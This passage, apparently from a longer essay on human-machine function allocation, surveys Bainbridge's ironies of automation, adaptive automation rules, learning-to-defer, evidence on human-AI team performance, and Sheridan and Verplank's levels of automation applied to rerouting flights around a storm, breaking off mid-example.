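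This reply also deals with Chapanis's point, because a panel can weigh cost and social values against performance. But the comparison of abilities then becomes only one consideration among several, and the allocation depends mostly on expert judgement. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, still saw little progress after some sixty years.

Data on machine performance has become easier to collect since Price wrote in 1985, because engineers can often run a program on thousands of recorded cases easily. Measuring how well controllers would do in a control room that doesn't exist is about as hard as it was then.

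### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, asked what becomes of the operator once the designer has finished. She was a psychologist at University College London and wrote mainly about industrial plants that run a continuous or batch process, with some examples from aircraft. Her argument goes like this:

1. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator gets whatever the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks.
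2. That collection usually includes monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and a current picture of its state. People acquire and keep these by running the process themselves.
4. Once the machine runs the process, the operator no longer does.
5. The operator therefore has a job that only somebody already in control could do properly.

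Fitts's group had worried that operators who only monitor would get bored and lose their skills, but Bainbridge explained in more detail how lost skill affects control. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles quickly, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may control it like an inexperienced operator. If she takes over and the readings swing about, she can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged her own last action. She also needs more skill than usual, because something has probably already gone wrong when she takes over.

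Knowledge of the process fades as well, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency does not have time for this.

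Monitoring is no easier. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not keep effective attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct.

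Bainbridge saw a deeper problem when the machine makes decisions, which the 2025 paper on AI tools for designers calls the monitoring paradox. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But the designer installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, so it is unclear whether to follow the operator or the computer when they disagree.

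One answer is that all this counts against careless allocation, and that designers can allocate with the operator's skills in mind. Many of Bainbridge's own remedies do so. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. Where people must follow the computer's decisions in detail, she wanted the computer to use methods and a speed they could follow, even if this made it less efficient. *How to make the most of your human* applies similar reasoning to airline pilots. It proposes that designers first ask why the aircraft needs a pilot, then allocate functions to suit that role rather than by who performs each one best.

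These remedies sacrifice some of the machine's advantage or require operators to spend paid hours practising. Bainbridge noted that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice at work.

Her argument is weaker where nobody has to take over. A plant that can shut itself down simply and cheaply should do so, as she said, and lost skill then matters much less. Her argument is also weaker where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Controllers can see that a proposed route clears the storm even if they could never have found it. It is harder for them to see whether a shorter safe route existed, so they can check safety better than efficiency.

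### The substitution myth

In Bainbridge's account, automation wears down the operator's abilities. Dekker and Woods (2002) made a broader claim, that automation transforms the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They rejected methods that treat a machine as a replacement part for a person, an assumption that critics call the substitution myth. The argument has four steps:

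1. The better-at rule uses scores that somebody measured or guessed before the new division of work existed.
2. The scores are valid afterwards only if moving one function to a machine leaves the other functions and the people doing them as they were.
3. In practice, people have to instruct the machine, interpret it and work around it, and their old tasks change too.
4. Designers therefore can't derive the division from a list of fixed strengths and weaknesses.

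The human's score in the rule should be written h(f, D) rather than h(f), where D is the whole division of work. The score therefore depends on the same division that the designer is using it to find.

Comparing whole divisions would avoid this but can take far more work. If ten functions each go entirely to the human or the machine, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible divisions, while the better-at rule requires ten comparisons. Mol and colleagues could test every division in their robot arm experiment because it involved only two functions, which give four possible divisions.

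In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) restate the objection with an example from surgery. New technology for monitoring patients on heart-lung bypass was supposed to help anaesthetic teams follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians had to connect, label and zero the sensors, then rearrange the display until it showed what the team needed. Staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although technicians had to rebuild it every time. A designer comparing how well people and machines monitor blood pressure would not have listed this work as a function, because it did not exist before the new technology.

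They also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software meant to smooth out differences from earlier 737s, and the manufacturer insisted that pilots who already flew those models needed no extra training. Before the first crash, pilots did not know the software existed. Their job had officially stayed the same, but it now included regaining control if the software wrongly pushed the nose down.

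Machine help can make results worse even when nothing fails. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operators kept making the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload. Something similar could easily happen with generative AI. A writer who gets a first draft from a language model has less to write, but she has to check claims she didn't research, so the time she saves depends on how long the checking takes.

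The objection has limits. Hollnagel and Dekker say that substitution can work when the parts of a system don't interact and don't wear appreciably. Using a calculator in place of a clerk who adds up columns of figures may come close to this. Where the parts do interact, a designer can still guess a division, try it out, measure people's performance under it and revise the guess, much as Price and Pulliam proposed. So the circularity in h(f, D) prevents a designer from working out the division in advance from a list, but the designer may still find a good one by trial.

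Dekker and Woods went further, urging developers to stop asking who does what and ask instead, "How do we make them get along together?" De Winter and Dodou report two replies. Gavan Lintern argued that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously abandon a concrete interest in function allocation. Sheridan pointed out that nobody had yet defined human-machine cooperation in usable terms. Advice to make a machine a good team player doesn't help engineers decide whether it should choose routes or only display the weather.

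Jamieson and Skraaning, who were criticising levels of automation and not the Fitts list, answer that critics need not offer a replacement. If a theory keeps failing to predict what happens, its users should be willing to drop it even with nothing to put in its place. This seems right about theories, but designers still have to decide who performs each function. Someone has already assigned the program a task before anyone asks how a controller and the program can work together. Later researchers in coactive design try to address both questions together by asking what the parties would need from each other to carry out each function.

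## Calculating who should do a task, case by case

A designer who divides work between people and machines in advance has to guess the conditions people will work under. In the 1970s, engineers at the University of Illinois tried leaving the decision until the work was under way, when a computer could calculate it from current conditions. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, traces the idea to 1974 and an Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The engineers had been busy getting the technology to work when they found situations in which the pilot and the computer each chose a reasonable course of action, but the two conflicted.

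### Two servers and one queue

Rouse (1977), in *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, proposed that humans and computers have overlapping responsibilities, and modelled this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Tasks arrive at random, and either the pilot or the computer can handle them. Chu and Rouse (1979), in *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, made the computer a backup that takes on tasks when the human's workload becomes excessive and gives them up when the workload is acceptable again.

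The calculation works like this:

- Inputs: the number of events nₖ waiting in each aircraft subsystem k, a cost rate cₖ for leaving that subsystem waiting, and two thresholds, M and m.
- Rule: add up N = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + … + cₖnₖ over all the subsystems. If N exceeds M when an event arrives, turn the computer on. Turn it off when N drops below m.
- Output: whether the computer is on or off. While it is on, it deals with waiting events in order of priority and leaves alone whatever the pilot is already handling.

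Suppose an engine event counts 3, any other event counts 1, and M is 4. The pilot handles three minor events alone, but an engine event and two minor ones add up to 5, which switches the computer on. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the computer from switching on and off each time an event arrives.

This form of rule came from work on queues with a single server that costs money to run and to switch on. In *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues review several proofs that a pair of thresholds is optimal for such queues.

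Chu and Rouse expected the human to be better than the computer at most tasks and short only of time, and they had evidence that people perform worse with too little to do. Although they concede in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation* that leaving the computer on all the time would be best if running and switching it carried almost no penalty, they looked for the shortest waits that kept the pilot's workload near an acceptable level.

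They found values for M by simulating 10,000 events in six equally important subsystems, with the pilot busy about 70% of the time:

| | Events arrive slowly | Events arrive quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot is flying | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot is flying by hand | 3 | 1 |

If each subsystem could have only one event waiting, a threshold of seven meant the computer never came on. A pilot with little else to do apparently did not need the computer's help.

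Chu and Rouse then tested the rule on eight engineering students, who flew a simulated Boeing 707 on a screen and watched six dials for events. Before the computer took an event, a label flashed for four seconds so that the student could take it instead. When the autopilot could fail and events came quickly, events waited an average of 19.0 seconds without the computer and 15.5 seconds with it at a fixed threshold of 3. Lowering the threshold to 1 whenever the student had to fly by hand cut the average wait to 13.3 seconds. With a reliable autopilot and few events, the average wait was about the same without the computer (9.7 seconds) as with it (9.8 seconds).

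The students found that the work took less effort with the computer's help. They didn't notice the changing threshold reducing their effort any further, probably because they were too busy restoring the autopilot when the threshold changed.

Chu and Rouse programmed the computer to work at the pilot's speed and make no mistakes, so the experiment shows that the switching rule worked, but not that a computer of the time could have done the job.

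The flashing label dealt with a problem Rouse had found in earlier simulations, where the human and the computer came into conflict less often the more each knew about the other's actions. Telling the pilot what the computer is doing is easier than keeping the computer informed about the pilot, who may spend more time reporting than working if he or she has to report every intention. In the experiment, the computer inferred the pilot's intentions by monitoring the keyboard and control stick.

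### Expected cost

Waiting time is a sensible measure when both parties do the job properly and differ only in how busy they are. For detecting failures, mistakes matter more. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for choosing between a human and a machine by expected value, meaning the average outcome over many cases. The criterion requires each party's probabilities of missing a real failure and of raising a false alarm, the benefit of right decisions and the harm of wrong ones, and the probability p that a failure is present.

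If right decisions cost nothing and bring no separate benefit, the expected cost of giving the task to one party is:

E = p × P(miss) × C(miss) + (1 − p) × P(false alarm) × C(false alarm)

The designer works out E for the human and for the machine and gives the task to whichever has the lower figure.

In an example with invented numbers, a missed failure does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1. The human misses 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of normal cases. The machine misses 2% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal cases.

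| Share of cases with a failure | Human's expected cost | Machine's expected cost | Who gets the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.100 + 0.020 = 0.120 | 0.020 + 0.050 = 0.070 | Machine |
| 0.1% | 0.010 + 0.020 = 0.030 | 0.002 + 0.050 = 0.052 | Human |

Each party's ability is the same in both rows. When failures are rare, almost every case is normal, so the machine's extra false alarms outweigh the failures it catches. The machine becomes the better choice when the failure rate exceeds about 0.37%, or one case in 270.

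The rule that each function should go to whoever does it better relied on a single score for each party. Here the score depends on the conditions, so the better choice can change from day to day even if the abilities of the human and the machine stay the same. For example, if failures are more common in icing weather, a program could recalculate the scores when the temperature drops and reassign the task.

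The inputs to this calculation are hard to get. Telling a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5% takes records of thousands of cases, and there may be no records of the worst failures. Error rates also vary with how cautious the machine or person is. A machine with a more cautious alarm setting misses less but gives more false alarms, and people shift in the same way when someone tells them how serious a miss would be. A fair comparison would first put each at its best setting.

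De Winter and Dodou complain more generally that formal models of allocation tend to cover a narrow kind of problem and that researchers have tested many of them only in the laboratory. One of their examples is a queueing model that delays messages to a driver according to the driver's age, the car's speed and the curve of the road. They doubt that its precise estimates of workload would hold in real traffic.

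### Adaptive automation: what triggers a change and who orders it

Engineers call a system adaptive when it reallocates functions during operation by some criterion meant to maintain performance or keep the operator's workload manageable. Inagaki describes pilots who have set up an automatic landing when strong winds force them to use the opposite runway, which lacks the equipment for one. They then have to fly by hand over mountains at a stressful moment. This reallocation isn't adaptive, because it wasn't made to maintain performance or manage the pilots' workload.

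Inagaki sorts the triggers into three groups:

- Critical events. The system reallocates a function when something specific happens, such as an incoming missile. This is the easiest kind to build, but it takes no account of how busy a particular operator is.
- Measurements of the operator, such as errors, heart rate or the size of the pupils. These fit the individual, but sensors can be expensive or oversensitive, and some operators dislike being watched. A drop in performance also shows up only after the operator needed help.
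- Models that predict workload or infer what the operator is trying to do. They could give earlier warning, if anyone had a good enough model.

One compromise is to monitor the operator's performance on a less important task. An operator under strain tends to neglect that task first, so worse performance on it can serve as a warning before the main task suffers.

A sensitive trigger can also do harm by switching control back and forth between human and machine. Inagaki cites an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which a tracking task alternated between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. Overly short cycles disrupted performance.

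Invocation authority is the authority to change who does a task. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, point out that who starts the automation and who stops it must be decided separately. A driver turns cruise control on and has to notice when to take over again, while an automatic parking system stops by itself when the car is parked. Either the human or the machine can also suggest a switch without forcing it, as a collision warning does.

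Rouse objected to many designers' view that the human should always have the final say, because people need help most when they have the least attention to spare for asking. Someone with time to instruct and supervise an aid could probably do the task without it.

The experiments Inagaki reviews give mixed results on whether the person or the computer should decide when to automate a task. One found that people managed a resource task more efficiently when they decided when to automate another task, and one found a slight disadvantage when the computer decided. Two others found better results when the computer decided. People were worse at turning on automation when their workload jumped unexpectedly, and tired people were less likely to turn it on even when they were supposed to.

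Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, had 40 people with no experience of the job do a simulated air traffic control task. A second task, watching a gauge, measured their workload and triggered changes in the automation. While the automation was on, people performed better if the computer had suggested it than if the computer had imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to be a burden when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, since approving them takes thought, but found no sign of this.

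These results may fit together, because people seem to do well with a choice when they have a moment to make it and badly when they are overloaded or exhausted. Inagaki reached a similar conclusion mathematically for an engine failure during take-off. The pilot should brake below a speed called V1 and continue the take-off at or above it. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge it, decide and act, and the alert may be false.

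Inagaki compared the expected losses and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have authority. The pilot should decide well below V1. The computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, who should have authority depends on the situation.

The alert's wording is part of the problem, because "engine failure" means the pilot should stop if it appears before V1 but continue the takeoff if it appears after. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. In a later experiment, better displays alone didn't make decisions as accurate as letting authority shift between pilot and computer did.

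### Learning to defer

Machine learning researchers call a version of this problem learning to defer. A program learns from past examples whether to handle a case, such as a medical scan, or pass it to a person. It makes this choice separately for each case, whereas Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion assigns a kind of task under given conditions.

Let x be the case, y the right answer, m(x) the machine's answer and h(x) the human's. A loss ℓ measures how bad an answer is, for instance 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and β is a fee for using the human's time. The loss for one case is:

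- ℓ(m(x), y) if the machine answers;
- ℓ(h(x), y) + β if the program defers to the human.

The optimal rule is to defer wherever the human's expected loss, including the fee, is lower than the machine's:

E[ℓ(h(x), y) | x] + β < E[ℓ(m(x), y) | x]

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) states this rule for any number of experts, each with a separate fee. For example, if the machine misreads 8% of a certain kind of scan and the radiologist misreads 5%, the machine should defer to the radiologist when the fee is 0.02 but not when it is 0.04.

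A program can't easily learn the rule by minimising this loss directly, because the loss jumps when the choice switches from one party to the other, and the usual training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore train on a smoother substitute and try to prove that it is consistent, meaning that the real loss approaches its minimum as the substitute approaches its own.

They have largely succeeded. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes proofs from 2025 that cover several experts, both when the predictor and the deferral rule are trained together and when the predictor is already trained and fixed. Such proofs provide little information about how many examples a program needs, and they take the experts' behaviour as given.

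Training examples are expensive to collect because the program has to learn where people go wrong as well as where it does. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) proposes a way to limit how often the program consults experts during training, an expense that most earlier work ignored. Harold Price complained in 1985 that designers lacked data on human performance. The same problem arises here, although a hospital with thousands of scans already read by its own radiologists has more data than a designer of control rooms had then.

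A more awkward problem is that the human's error rate can depend on the deferral rule. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that training on unbalanced data can change the mix of cases that a program defers to a person. In its user study, people who received mostly one kind of case were less accurate on that kind. The likely reason is that people who have given the same answer many times in a row start to doubt it and wrongly switch, as they do on multiple-choice tests. A radiologist's error rate on ordinary scans may therefore differ from her error rate on the scans the program sends her. Critics of substitution made the same point about whole jobs, that how well people perform depends on how the work is divided.

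Deferral also wastes information. In a worked example in *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the machine has access to one feature of a case and the human to another. Each is right half the time, so any rule for choosing between them is also right half the time, but a predictor that combines the machine's signal with the human's feature does better. This can happen when the answer depends on whether two clues match, because neither clue is useful alone.

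### Whether pairs beat the better party

If choosing one party wastes information, combining the two should do better than either. For detection tasks, *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) gives an upper limit on the gain. Let d′ measure how well an observer can tell a signal from noise. The best a human and an alarm can do together is:

d′(together) = √(d′(human)² + d′(machine)²)

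A human with a d′ of 1.5 and a machine with a d′ of 2 could together reach 2.5 if they have independent evidence and somebody weighs it correctly.

Real human-AI pairs often fall well short. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, yielding 370 effect sizes. The experiments measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together, so they could compare each combination with whichever did better alone. They registered their plan in advance and expressed results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores.

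Human-AI combinations outperformed humans alone by a g of 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. According to the summary in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), combinations gained 0.46 over the better party when that was the human and lost 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that combinations also tended to show losses in tasks that involved making decisions and gains in tasks that involved creating something. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

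Most of those experiments used traditional AI rather than generative models, but newer studies show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis*, an update published by the same research group in October 2026, is a meta-analysis that adds new studies automatically. Across 1,955 effect sizes, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53. Only 171 effect sizes also included the AI working alone, and in these the combination fell short of the better of the human or AI alone by 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The earlier shortfall of 0.23 lies inside that interval, so it isn't clear that combinations have got worse, but they don't seem to have improved.

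Results vary widely around the averages. *AutoAnalysis* attributes over 90% of this variation to real differences between studies rather than chance, so many pairs do perform better than either member alone.

One reason for the losses is that people weigh advice badly. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* found that operators tend to follow some of a decision aid's advice but also want to contribute something themselves, so they usually give the aid too much or too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a study in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. It also cites one in which recruiters read CVs less carefully when they had better AI.

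An AI's stated confidence may help people tell its good advice from its bad. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gave people advice from AIs that were each right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. People whose AI had more informative confidence were more likely to score higher than either they or the AI did alone. An improvement of 0.1 in how well confidence separated the answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was associated with a gain of about two percentage points over the better of the two solo scores.

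Another way is to use a formula to weigh human and machine judgments. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed clinicians and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because the two made different mistakes, which cancelled out. With this method, nobody has to decide whether to trust a machine's suggestion, but each case needs several opinions, which a hospital at night may not have.

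In the 2024 results, adding a person lowered the average score on tasks where the AI outperformed the person. As AI improves, there will be more of these tasks, so a designer can't assume that the pair will be more accurate than the AI alone. There may still be good reasons to keep the person, such as catching a rare disaster that barely affects an average score.

### Choosing the costs and the rule

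Every calculation in this section needs numbers that can't be obtained by measuring the human and the machine. Chu and Rouse's rule needs a cost rate for each subsystem, Sheridan and Parasuraman's needs a penalty for a miss, and a deferral program needs a loss and a fee. Some limit or penalty on false alarms is unavoidable because, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes, a checker could otherwise detect every error by rejecting everything.

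Someone also has to choose what to minimise. Inagaki describes a simulation of an emergency procedure for a leaking steam generator in a nuclear plant. The operators finished fastest, on average, when the computer acted after giving them a limited time to veto. Their mental workload was lightest when it acted first and told them afterwards. The better arrangement depends on whether the plant's managers care more about speed or mental workload.

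Minimising the average cost is only one possible criterion, and Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss others. An organisation that couldn't survive a single miss might give the task to whichever of the human or machine misses less often, regardless of false alarms. In the worked example, the machine misses less often at both failure rates.

In most of these systems, the designer or the employer chooses the settings beforehand, and the computer then applies them case by case. The pilot in Chu and Rouse's experiment could overrule any of the computer's decisions but didn't set the threshold at which it stepped in. Small changes in these settings can change who gets the task. In the example, failures occurred in 1% of cases and a miss was treated as 100 times as bad as a false alarm, so the machine got the task. If a miss is less than about 37 times as bad, the human should get it. An airline, which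 pays for needless diversions, might well choose a lower figure than its passengers would.

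## The ten levels of Sheridan and Verplank

Chu and Rouse's rule assigns each event to either the pilot or the computer. But a human and a computer often share a single decision, as when a program proposes a route and a controller approves it. Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) lists ten ways to divide such a decision between them. The table takes up three pages of the 188-page report, most of which deals with underwater vehicles, their arms and sensors, and the people who operate them from the surface.

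### Robot arms under the sea

In 1966 the United States lost a hydrogen bomb in the sea off Palomares, Spain. The crewed submersible *Alvin* became entangled while marking the spot and then stayed away, so an unmanned vehicle made the attachments and raised the bomb. In *Superman*, a report on a system for controlling robot arms, Brooks and Sheridan count more than 50 sophisticated unmanned vehicles in use within a decade.

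The operators of these vehicles were safe on the surface but sometimes had to work through a very poor connection. A cable long enough for deep water is heavy and drags on the vehicle. Signals could be sent by sound instead, but sound takes about a second to travel 1,600 metres, and a sound channel carried only a tenth as much information as a coaxial cable. At that depth, a command took a second to reach the vehicle. A coarse television picture took another second to start arriving and two more to complete, so an operator who nudged the arm waited about four seconds for a full picture of the result. Experiments on controlling arms in space had found that delays could make a task take four times as long or more.

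Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed one remedy, a "predictor" display laid over the slow video to help the operator see ahead. In simulations, people using it controlled the vehicle well under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

A more ambitious remedy was to put a computer in the vehicle and let it do short pieces of work by itself. With the SUPERMAN system, an operator could guide the robot hand to a nut and then start a program that gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the nut did not come off, the program turned it again. Brooks and Sheridan found that, even with a perfect connection, this kind of control could improve on every form of manual control they tested except one, in which the robot arm copied the operator's movements and let the operator feel the forces on it.

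Nobody had the devices or the understanding to build completely autonomous robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the ten levels as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without them. Sheridan and Verplank thought that computers would replace some human functions but put greater demands on others, and they did not expect the operator to become less important as computers improved.

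### Sharing and trading control

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing control, where the person and the computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading it, where one hands a task over to the other completely. A computer that shares control can play two roles:

- It can relieve the operator by making the work easier, for example by keeping a robot hand level so that it doesn't spill a liquid while the operator moves it.
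- It can extend what the operator is able to do, for example by cancelling out the vehicle's drift so that the operator can work on a valve as if both were standing still.

Trading control gives the computer two other roles:

- It can back up the operator by standing ready to take over if the operator fails.
- It can replace the operator.

They had no quantitative theory to go with these distinctions but found them useful for thinking about which kinds of computer aid to build.

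Trading control back to the human can be awkward. A SUPERMAN operator could interrupt the computer by pulling on the control arm, but by then the robot arm had usually moved to a different position. The system had to remove this difference before manual control could resume. A controller who takes a reroute back from a program has a similar problem if her picture of the traffic is a few minutes old.

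The ten levels suit traded control better than shared control. If a controller drags a route across her screen while a program continuously bends it away from a storm, both are shaping the route at the same time, and it is hard to say which level applies. Johnson and colleagues object more generally that the levels encourage designers to see work as a sequence of steps when much of it happens at once.

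### Entropy and what gets automated first

Sheridan and Verplank observed that designers automate routine, low-entropy tasks first. Entropy, in the sense used in communication theory, measures uncertainty about which of several things will happen. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gives an example with 16 possible states of the world. Someone with no idea which is true faces log₂ 16 = 4 bits of entropy. If she assigns one state a probability of a half and two others a quarter each, the entropy is 1.5 bits, and if she is certain, it is zero.

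Suppose there are four standard detours around the storm. On ordinary evenings, one of them is right 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, so the entropy is about 0.24 bits. On a night with storms everywhere, all four are equally likely to be right and the entropy is 2 bits. A designer would probably automate the choice on ordinary evenings first.

The same idea applies within a task. Picking up a tool from a rack on the vehicle takes the same arm movements every time, so SUPERMAN could do it alone. A nut might be anywhere, so the operator found it and the program did the rest. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe this as the system's general plan, in which the operator handles the unpredictable portions of a task and the machine handles the well-defined ones.

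This is fairly loose evidence. Brooks and Sheridan graph task entropy against degree of automation, but they label the axes with words such as "prespecified" and "unpredictable" instead of numbers. Entropy also doesn't measure what is at stake. The observation fits machines that follow written instructions better than programs that learn from examples, which can handle variety that no designer specified.

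### The ten levels applied to the storm

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, printed the shortened list of levels that most people now cite. Here is how it would work for a controller and a program that have to get a flight around a storm:

| Level | Finds routes | Narrows them down | Selects one | Approves it | Sends the clearance | Program tells the controller |
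|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | Controller | Controller | No separate step | Controller | Nothing |
| 2 | Program | Controller | Controller | No separate step | Controller | All the routes |
| 3 | Program | Program, to a few | Controller | No separate step | Controller | A few routes |
| 4 | Program | Program, to one | Controller, who may reject it | No separate step | Controller | One route |
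| 5 | Program | Program | Program | Controller, by saying yes | Program | Its choice, before acting |
| 6 | Program | Program | Program | Controller, by not objecting in time | Program | Its choice, before acting |
| 7 | Program | Program | Program | Nobody | Program | What it did, always |
| 8 | Program | Program | Program | Nobody | Program | What it did, if she asks |
| 9 | Program | Program | Program | Nobody | Program | What it did, if the program decides to |
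| 10 | Program | Program | Program | Nobody | Program | Nothing, since it ignores her |

Levels 4 and 5 are similar in that the program offers one route and the controller can reject it. At level 4 she issues the clearance herself, while at level 5 she presses a button and the program issues it.

The list covers only one human, here the controller, so it leaves out the pilot. Even at level 10, where the program ignores the controller, it has to send the pilot the new route or the aircraft won't turn. The pilot may refuse the route after seeing hail ahead. A reroute that is fully automatic for the controller can therefore still be at something like level 5 for the pilot.

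Real systems tend to use only some of the ten levels. An article on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, puts the decision aids that were starting to reach air traffic controllers at levels 2 to 5. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) found only five of the ten levels in use across 36 systems in which a person and a program explore data together. Twenty of these systems were at level 3, where the program offers the user a few options.

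### What the shortened list leaves out

The original table was narrower than most of its later users assume. According to Johnson and colleagues, its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 therefore described the complete automation of one step, such as choosing one flight's route, not the automation of air traffic control as a whole.

It also had three columns. The first described the arrangement in words, the second listed the human's functions and the third the computer's. Arrows between the second and third columns showed how each function led to the next. Sheridan and Verplank built the levels from six functions: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it.

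Level 6 shows how much the shortening removed. In the 2000 list it is a single line, in which the computer gives the human a restricted time to veto an action before carrying it out. In the original, as Johnson and colleagues reproduce it, the steps for a reroute would be roughly these:

1. The controller requests options.
2. The program finds them.
3. The controller asks the program to select one.
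4. The program selects one.
5. The controller approves it.
6. The program sends the clearance.

In this version the controller starts the process and asks for the selection, whereas in the short line she appears only as someone who might object. A reader of the short line could easily build a program that reroutes flights without a request from the controller and call it level 6.

The timing also changed. In the original description, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", while the shortened one mentions only a restricted time. A program that gives a busy controller three seconds fits the shortened description but hardly the original. This seems like the most serious loss, because a veto is useful only if the human has time to use it.

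The original also has a flaw. Johnson and colleagues point out that the description of level 6 calls for a way to stop the action, but the six functions don't include stopping.

The two ends of the scale also changed. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) describes the lowest levels of the original as those where the human does everything until the computer carries out the decision. In the 2000 list, the computer at level 1 offers no help at all. A controller who picks a route unaided and has a computer transmit it would be at level 1 of the 1978 list but doesn't fit any level of the 2000 list. At the top, the computer at the original level 10 decided whether to do the job at all, which the 2000 wording "decides everything" covers only vaguely.

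Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected". In a comment in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he also argues that a science of function allocation may be unachievable and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

### Several quantities on one scale

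Numbering the levels from 1 to 10 suggests that something increases at each step, as temperature does on a thermometer. But different steps change different things:

- From 1 to 2, the program takes over finding the routes.
- From 2 to 4, it offers fewer of them.
- From 4 to 5, it takes over sending the clearance.
- From 5 to 6, the controller's silence changes from a no to a yes.
- From 6 to 7, she loses the chance to stop the action beforehand.
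- From 7 to 9, the program's duty to inform her gets weaker.

A designer can vary most of these separately, so some systems fit two levels at once. Suppose a program shows the controller three routes and sends the one it ranks highest if she hasn't picked one within a minute. It is at level 3 because it offers a few options and at level 6 because it acts if she doesn't respond.

Johnson and colleagues trace part of the problem to the six functions. Getting options, selecting and starting are parts of the task, while requesting, approving and telling are interactions between the human and the machine. They also doubt that the levels are ordered by autonomy. A program that filters the options may have more power than the controller who selects one, if she has no other way to learn what the options are, even though finding options may seem a lesser job than selecting one.

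The upper levels are especially hard to rank. At levels 7, 8 and 9, the program can choose the same routes and send the same clearances. A program at level 9 needs more ability than one at level 7, since it has to judge what the controller needs to know, but it isn't obvious that she has less control. With forty flights to watch, she may be better off with three well-chosen messages than with forty. Level 8 has a different weakness, because she has to suspect something before she thinks to ask.

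*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025), a paper on systems that combine people, software and physical equipment, defines each level by the set of actions the automation can control. If each set contains the one below it, the order is clear, because automation at a higher level can do everything it can at a lower one and more. If only actions that affect the flight counted, Sheridan and Verplank's levels 7 to 9 would become a single level.

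### Approval and the time-limited veto

Level 6 counts as more automation than level 5 because the program can act without the controller's approval. Whether less human judgement goes into the decisions depends on how much time the controller has to veto them and how she uses it.

In an invented example, the program proposes 100 reroutes during an evening, and 10 of them are bad. The controller recognises every bad route she examines, and bad routes are equally common among those she examines and those she doesn't.

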